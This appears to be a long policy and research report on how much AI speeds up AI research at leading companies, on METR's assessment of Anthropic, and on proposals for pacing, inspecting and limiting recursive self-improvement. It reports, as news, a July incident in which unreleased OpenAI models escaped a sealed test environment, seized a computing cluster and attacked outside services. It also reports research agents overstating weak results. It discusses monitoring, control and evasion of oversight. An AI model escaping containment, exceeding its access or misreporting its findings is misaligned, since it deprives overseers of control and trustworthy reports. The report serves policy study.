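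Companies cannot solve a shortage of experts with money alone when hardly anyone has the expertise. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. To train models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, but there are few good ones to hire. He said that expanding too quickly would "just produce slop". This does not show that the shortage would last, because AI may learn to build good environments itself. Davidson's argument has the opposite weakness, since it assumes a breakthrough in learning that AI would first have to achieve without the improved learning it would bring.

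Reed's argument is stronger for chip production and other physical work than for the software loop. Every experiment an AI company runs produces data, and the company already has records of its researchers' past attempts and their results. Those records are less useful for judging a research direction whose value becomes clear only after years. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to slow the loop than to stop it, and Reed himself predicts a delay of years.

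### Measurements that would settle the disputes

Resolving the dispute over diminishing returns mainly requires better figures on how quickly the leading models are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Among his simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could supply most of the evidence by publishing how much compute they use to train new models and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AIs that do research.

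To test for a compute bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company randomly gives its teams different amounts of labour and compute. Using AI agents as the extra labour could keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers achieved little without more compute, that would favour the low estimate of σ. Companies could also test how often improvements found in small models still work in the largest ones, and whether AI is getting better at predicting which will.

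To check the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, a company could randomly assign its researchers either its newest model or the previous one and compare how much research they complete. This would measure the value of one step in capability, which surveys about the total benefit of AI do not measure.

The disagreement between Reed and Davidson depends on how much human-made data a model needs to become competent at an unfamiliar kind of research, and on how quickly that amount is falling. Developers could measure both by training successive models on limited records of expert work and testing them on projects whose outcomes the models had not seen.

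## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies publish three kinds of figures about their models' work: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes, and the research speed-up. Only the speed-up measures how much AI adds to the pace of progress, and it can stay small while the other two approach 100%.

Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of a research team's work ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 19, with 9 for the accelerated part and 10 for everything else. The team works about five times faster, and its members spend more than half their time on the work AI doesn't speed up, up from a tenth.

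AI progress speeds up by less than that, because faster researchers still need compute for their experiments and better software is only one source of better models. The table below assumes that labour and compute matter equally in research (the case where σ is 1), so software progress speeds up by the square root of the team's gain. It also assumes that half of past progress came from software and half from larger training runs, and that training runs keep growing as before.

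| Share of work that AI makes ten times faster | Speed of the team | Pace of software progress | Pace of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |

On these assumptions, the overall pace doubles only once AI has accelerated nearly all the work.

### Code written and tasks completed

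Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work increases the amount of code but may do very little to improve the next model.

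Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much eight times as much code would raise a researcher's productivity. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone would more than double it (Kwa 2026). The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as a line was before 2025, which Anthropic's caveat gives some reason to doubt. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Counting tasks measures research more closely than counting lines of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. An earlier measure counted a coding session as successful if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.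 In both measures, Anthropic's own models rated work done by similar models.

OpenAI found that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. But an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI also measured the agents' success rates, which generally rose between January and July, although people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did.

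OpenAI's staff say the agents are especially good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. But the agents' uneven abilities limit the speed-up, because researchers spend a growing share of their time on the work that agents do badly.

AI does best when people have already set the goal and how to score it. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

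In a longer test, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result later failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

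Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because Anthropic used only cases where the researcher's choice could have been better, the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. It is stronger evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones.

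### Research without a fixed score

Salvaggio's doubts about AI's judgement drew on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested this kind of work directly. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chip use and open access to the web, but could not look up the papers' findings because they were not yet online. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

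The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions close to those the authors had taken. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small datasets they picked by hand or made up, and they presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

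Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. More capable models have come out since, although Epoch AI found in October that two models could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen.

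The rejections are compatible with AI doing a large share of the work. An agent that does all the engineering in a project but chooses the wrong experiments has done most of the work, measured in hours or lines of code. But the project fails unless a person chooses the experiments, so for most companies today, the speed-up depends on how many good choices each researcher can make.

### How much faster the researchers are

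In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, defines the claimed gain strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if it had no AI but its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

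People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Participants in METR's early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR 2026). In METR's later survey of AI use, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result. Anthropic's researchers were using far better models, so they may not have been wrong by a similar amount. But the result is a good reason to look for evidence in the models that the research produces.

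### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mainly to analyse data. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

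METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the finding concerns only performance on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the gain may not carry over to more complex work.

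The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

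METR's staff guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. AI would then be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). METR thinks other factors played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

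Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, according to Anthropic, it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The rise in benchmark scores is public, but METR's reasons for crediting most of it to AI are not, so the 80% figure depends heavily on trust in METR's judgement.

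Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

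METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What else could have raised the pace

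If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra estimates how much more by working backwards through roughly the same steps as the table above. Doubling the overall pace through software alone would require software progress to be about two and a half to three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast if labour and experiment compute matter equally. She arrives at roughly tenfold because faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling, and the staff were again estimating their own productivity.

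A larger supply of compute could have contributed to faster AI progress. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) calculates that the company's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But growth at a constant rate would not explain a change in the pace of progress, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it either.

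Compute for experiments is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To triple software progress with labour alone, AI would have to make labour about 7.4 times as productive. If research compute also tripled, labour would need to be only three times as productive. With this adjustment, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If the overall pace has doubled, the research speed-up would then be less than about 1.3.

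He bases his estimate on Anthropic's incentives, but how the company actually divided its compute would be better evidence. It is also unclear what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then some of the progress from those chips is an indirect effect of AI. But AI could not have supplied the chips itself, so the software loop on its own is weaker than METR's figure suggests.

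A change in training methods is another possible explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) raised it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in a November 2026 comment about Epoch AI's public index. The best score in the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. The scores of Anthropic's models did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025.

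OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different dates, and the industry as a whole did not speed up a second time, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. This explanation fits the timing well, and METR thinks factors other than AI influenced the start of the acceleration. But AI's contribution could still have grown afterwards, and METR's unpublished evidence concerns that possibility.

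### One-off or compounding gains

A one-off gain would raise the pace of progress once, so the line on a graph of the index would become steeper and then stay straight. If the gains compound, each model speeds up work on its successor by more than the last one did, and the line keeps getting steeper.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sudden jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, would fit the published scores of released models reasonably well. Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that pattern, and including the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data. On that reading, a single large model accounts for part of the apparent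 acceleration, and a smaller but real increase in the rate of progress accounts for the rest.

Even if progress holds steady at twice the old pace, AI's contribution could be growing. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so research effort must grow faster to keep the pace constant. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the old rate, so the extra effort must come from AI. If AI's help stopped increasing, progress should gradually slow towards the old rate. But OpenAI's scores rose along a fairly straight line after 2024, when AI gave researchers much less help. Apparently, a new training method with plenty of room for improvement can also sustain a faster pace for a long time.

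The twelvefold gain that staff reported may not be enough for a self-sustaining loop. Under the central assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, such a loop would have required about a ninefold gain by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, and the required gain doubles with every further 4.5 points on the index. A twelvefold gain would be enough only if Anthropic's internal models scored no more than about two points above Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models gain two points in less than a month at the recent pace, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year.

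The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is therefore stronger than the evidence that the speedup compounds. AI is very probably making Anthropic's research faster, and the resulting models then help with the next round of research. But the public data contain only one change of pace, about a year old, and extra compute and reasoning training may explain a good part of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

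The next year of scores should be more informative. If research compute keeps growing at its recent rate and the gains compound, Anthropic's models should improve by clearly more than 29 points. A gain of about 29 points would fit a lasting increase in pace, and a return towards the earlier rate of about 15 would suggest the increase was temporary.

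## Proposals to limit the use of AI in AI research

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement, published on 28 July, in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government for a way to slow AI development. The software developer Simon Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

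### The case for slowing the loop

The signatories fear that automated research could push AI "beyond our ability to understand or control". Some explained their concerns in comments beside their names. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would make misuse and misalignment much more damaging. He worried that safety work would fall behind and that "margins for error will become increasingly small". Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wanted more time, but wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

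AI could also speed up safety research. The Claude agents that outdid two human researchers in a week were working on a safety problem. The case for limits therefore depends on dangers growing faster than protections even when AI speeds up both. Computer security offers some evidence that they do. In the first weeks of a project to find flaws in widely used software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones, and Anthropic reports that patching them then became the bottleneck. The gap may be wider in biology, where a countermeasure to an engineered virus has to be tested and manufactured.

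The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes two ways automated research could add to the danger. It could bring threats forward, leaving less time to prepare, and it could reduce human oversight. IFP cites a July 2026 incident in which several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Such failures become more likely if models improve much faster than the systems that monitor them. Anthropic adds that rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next.

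The argument is weaker for alignment than for security, because much alignment research happens on computers and AI can speed it up. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating their research, but says the resulting risks are hard to evaluate. Slowing down also has drawbacks, such as later cures for diseases. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, President Trump dismissed the concern and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating it.

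### Requests and conditional offers

The signatories of the July statement asked the American government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down, and Notebookcheck, which names the organisers as two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, stresses that the statement is not a request to stop anything. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but the statement does not specify how fast would be too fast or who would decide.

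In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes, all of which Anthropic left open. Anthropic accepts that it could pause alone immediately, but thinks that this would mainly change which company led.

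On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed it. The whole sequence took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. The proposal involves outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments, according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026). Those measures would make a slowdown easier to arrange, but they don't specify how fast AI development should proceed.

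### Calls for limits now

Two days later Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted governments to make companies report serious incidents and to verify what their models can do. Türk also made a stronger demand in the letter, according to Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) wrote that Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel made the same call on 28 September.

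Anthropic has offered to stop once others agree to do the same, while Türk and Brakel want companies to hold back until they can show that continuing is safe. A limit that takes effect immediately needs a definition of recursive self-improvement from the start, and Brakel's statement doesn't give one. Anthropic defines it as a system building its successor with full autonomy, and a limit on that would stop nothing that companies say they are doing today. If the term covers any AI contribution to better AI, the limit would apply to almost every engineer at every AI company.

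### Treaties and long delays

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the computation used in a training run and enforce the cap by tracking chips. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

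A cap on computation alone would weaken over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Davidson and colleagues estimate they recently have, then after two years a training run at the cap would achieve what had initially taken nine times as much computation, and after five years, 243 times as much. The research ban is meant to prevent this. It would apply to people as well as AI, so inspectors would not have to determine which had done the work. They would still have to distinguish dangerous research from harmless research, which may be no easier.

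The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. IFP cites the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic as expecting full automation of AI research in 2028. If those leaders are right, the plan would have to hold for about twelve years after companies could otherwise have closed the software loop. Limits on software research alone would be unlikely to achieve that, because twelve years is long enough to build several generations of chip factories. The plan would also have to address the chip loops.

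### Bills before Congress

None of these proposals is law. The American bill closest to pacing is the SAFE AI Act, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the accelerating example of the growth equation, where *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, software efficiency would double nearly four times in those 18 months.

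Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would do less to slow recursive self-improvement, because companies often use a new model for their own research before releasing it. The steps the US government has already taken have the same limitation, since they affected access to finished models. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

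California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but according to IFP they require no disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to reveal that its models had escaped in July.

### Thresholds first, then a shift of resources

IFP's proposal falls between immediate limits and no limits. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. It would intervene only if a company crossed one, and would then encourage the company to move staff and chips from that research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. The company could spread AI by, for example, serving more customers or building scientific tools. It could make automation safer by studying the models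 themselves or strengthening society's defences.

IFP does not think present conditions justify such a shift. It also expects that progress under its plan could be much faster than today's. The purpose would be to prevent weekly or daily jumps like the one at Claude Mythos, which greatly raised the cyber abilities of the best models.

Thresholds are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about the future. Someone who thinks a compute bottleneck will stop the acceleration should expect the threshold never to take effect, and so has little to lose by accepting it. Moving chips from research to serving customers also costs a company less than switching them off, because customers pay. But the company can spend that revenue on more chips, which strengthens the slower feedback loop through the wider economy.

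The plan depends on recognising the threshold in time. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in its own safety policy by mid-July, months before the company said it might soon cross it. If a company and its reviewers can differ by months over a threshold the company wrote, a government would need either a simpler measure or a wide margin of safety.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would limit | When the limit would start |
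|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | The pace of automated AI development | Not specified |
| Anthropic's offer | Anthropic and other developers near the frontier | Frontier AI development | When the others verifiably slow down |
| Türk and the Future of Life Institute | AI companies, under pressure from governments | Use of recursive self-improvement | Immediately, until research makes it safe |
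| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Countries that join the treaty | Size of training runs, and dangerous research by anyone | When the treaty takes effect |
| IFP | AI companies, through government incentives | Only the research judged most dangerous | When a company crosses a threshold |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | AI developers under American law | How fast capabilities grow | When the government requires it |

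### Where ordinary help ends

Most of these limits require someone to decide which uses of AI count as self-improvement, and work at AI companies is hard to classify this way. At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging flag caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, rather than the two or three days it would normally take.

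This was debugging in the ordinary sense, and the same skill would fix crashes at a bank, but it also let the training of AI models resume days sooner. A rule against such work would forbid most software engineering at an AI company, while an exception for it would permit a large part of what now speeds up the research. Anthropic has faced the same difficulty in limiting how Claude helps customers develop models.

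One option is to restrict AI research only when it happens without human involvement. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system proposing, making, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. The definition is clear, but a company can avoid a restriction based on it by keeping one person in the process. According to *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments as people direct. That work is not recursive self-improvement under this definition because people are still involved.

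How much a person slows the loop depends on what they have to do. Suppose a project takes researchers 100 hours without AI, and AI can do its share in 2 hours. The figures below are invented and exclude the time experiments take to run on the chips.

| What a person must do | Human hours per project | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the result | 1 | 33 times |
| Check the code and the main findings | 10 | 8 times |
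| Choose the question, design the experiments and check the findings | 30 | 3 times |

A rule that only requires human approval would leave most of the speed-up from AI in place. An AI company could also hire more approvers or have each one work faster. Anthropic has found that review does slow work down when reviewers take it seriously. It now also has Claude check every proposed change for defects before the change is made. A law requiring a person to "review" such changes would have to specify how much of the reading that person must do.

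Lawmakers could instead base rules on what a model is able to do. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have, "when unprompted", shown that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This test might not cover any of the leading models in use today, because staff give them their tasks, but it would cover all of them if the words "when unprompted" were removed. A mistake in either direction would do limited damage because the bill would only require reports, whereas in a ban the same wording would determine whether the AI industry could keep operating.

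The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a programme on recursive self-improvement. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of it need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like". Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

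Considering how a model is set up is more promising than looking for a single boundary, because the same model can be harmless in one set-up and risky in another. A model that suggests a line of code to an engineer has little control over what happens next. The same model could also be given a budget of chips, permission to start training runs and the job of judging the results. A rule could address each of those powers separately.

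An essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu gives a fairly complete example of this approach. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) sets out five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated running and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Restricted resources and compulsory outside tests |
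| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development, and joint international evaluation of every experiment |

Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up a piece of training code fits level 2. The agents that designed their own experiments on supervising stronger models fit level 3. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, well short of the "most" that level 4 requires, so the company as a whole would have been below that level, although single projects may have reached it.

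The levels are easier to apply to a whole project than to day-to-day work, because an agent might fix a bug at level 1, tune a setting at level 2 and try its own idea at level 3 within an hour, on the same chips. A company would have to apply the strictest rule to everything or switch permissions on and off as the work changed. The share of research that AI does also depends on how one counts. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but failed at the research.

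The same scheme includes a rule that no single system should propose a change, make it and judge whether it worked. This avoids some of these difficulties, because an inspector could check it without deciding whether the change was "real" research. The rule would affect current practice, since Anthropic uses Claude models to rate the work of other Claude models. But a company could comply by having a different AI do the judging, which might make the research more reliable without slowing it down.

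Governments could also limit the pace of AI progress or the inputs to it, rather than the tasks that AI performs. The draft SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, whoever or whatever is responsible. Regulators would not have to classify tasks such as debugging, but the limits would also restrict progress that came from human ideas or more chips. Alternatively, a government could cap an input, such as the amount of compute that a company may use to run research agents. OpenAI already tracks this figure as a share of its research compute. A cap would be crude, since it would treat an agent fixing a typing error and an agent inventing a training method alike. It would also have to be lowered repeatedly as models became more efficient. However, it would give inspectors a number to check, unlike definitions based on autonomy.

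### What an inspector could check

A limit that nobody can verify favours whoever is willing to break it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Vincent Conitzer, 2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same decision. A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how reliably an inspector would have to detect violations.

Suppose there are two companies. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Without an agreement, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Now suppose that both agree to slow down, and that an inspector catches a cheat with probability *q*, after which both race. Cheating is then worth

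4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement only if *q* is above one third. An inspector who caught half of all cheats would be good enough. But if racing alone were worth 10, perhaps because the winner would keep its lead for good, *q* would have to be above seven ninths, or about 78%. Anthropic expects the incentive to cheat quietly to be enormous for this reason. The more decisive people believe an intelligence explosion would be, the better the inspection has to be.

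Inside a company that admits inspectors, there is plenty to look at. IFP lists information that companies could publish, and an inspector could ask for the same records:

- how much compute goes to training, to experiments and to customers;
- how much of the experimental compute runs experiments that AI designed;
- how often a person reviews or steps in, for each kind of task;
- how large the tasks are that staff hand to AI;
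- how far the models in internal use are ahead of the public ones.

The second and third items are directly relevant to whether people still direct the research. With tamper-proof logs, which the Huxiu essay recommends, an inspector could pick a finished improvement at random and trace who proposed it, who ran the tests and who accepted the result. Interviews would help show whether the reviewers understood what they approved. Whistleblower protection also matters, because a company could label research as customer work and its staff would probably know.

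METR's visit to Anthropic shows the limits of voluntary cooperation. METR's estimate that the pace had about doubled was still too uncertain for a regulator to enforce a cap at that level with, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the whole idea, points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. An official inspector would need a legal right to see the evidence and some say over what is published.

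Several proposals would provide people for this work. Brakel says that Amodei and Altman have both suggested on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems, but testing a finished model is a different job from checking how much AI contributed to the research behind it. IFP would place staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, inside the companies. It wants the centre to have 184 employees and at least $84 million a year, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

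Limits are harder to verify abroad than at home. IFP thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies today with only the threat of legal action, but that this might put them at a disadvantage to Chinese companies. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the equipment has many other uses. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex process of arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down.

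Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need so much power and so many chips. An inspector could count the chips and measure the electricity, and a cap on the size of training runs could build on those checks. A ban on automated research would be harder to verify, because the same chips can run the same model for a customer or for a research team, and nobody outside the building can tell which. Proving what the chips are doing, without giving away a company's code or its customers' data, would take new hardware and software. IFP wants government and industry to build prototypes, test them and then construct one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute that don't depend on another country's consent. Anthropic cites the treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as a sign that verification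 can work, but the methods and the trust behind such agreements took decades to build.

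## Whether research knowledge can be kept out of a model

If a company's models didn't know how to do AI research, checking how the company uses them would matter less. Good imagined people teaching a machine about its own construction, and developers could try to leave out that step.

In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that developers remove machine-learning papers and the main online forums about AI alignment from the text they train models on. His aim was to make models safer rather than to delay an intelligence explosion. He thought a model that knows little about how people train and test it should find it harder to evade their control. Millidge guessed that these two sources contain about 80% of the relevant material. He preferred that AI companies agree on the restriction, but thought any of them could start alone.

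Millidge expected people to object that the models would become less capable. Training on computer code seems to improve a model's general reasoning, and machine-learning papers might have a similar effect. He replied that the text to be removed is a tiny part of a modern training set, and that developers already discard good text for legal reasons. He thought they should accept any remaining loss. But he was more confident that removing the forums would be harmless than that removing the papers would be.

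Another objection is that companies want AI to help with alignment research, and a model that had never read any would be a poor assistant. Millidge proposed training the model without this material, testing whether it is safe, and only then teaching the research to a specialised version under close monitoring. This may serve his purpose, but it is less useful for delaying an intelligence explosion. Much alignment research is machine-learning research, so the specialised version could also help make models more capable. The company would then need a rule about how its staff use that version, which keeping the knowledge out was supposed to avoid.

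### Filtering documents before training

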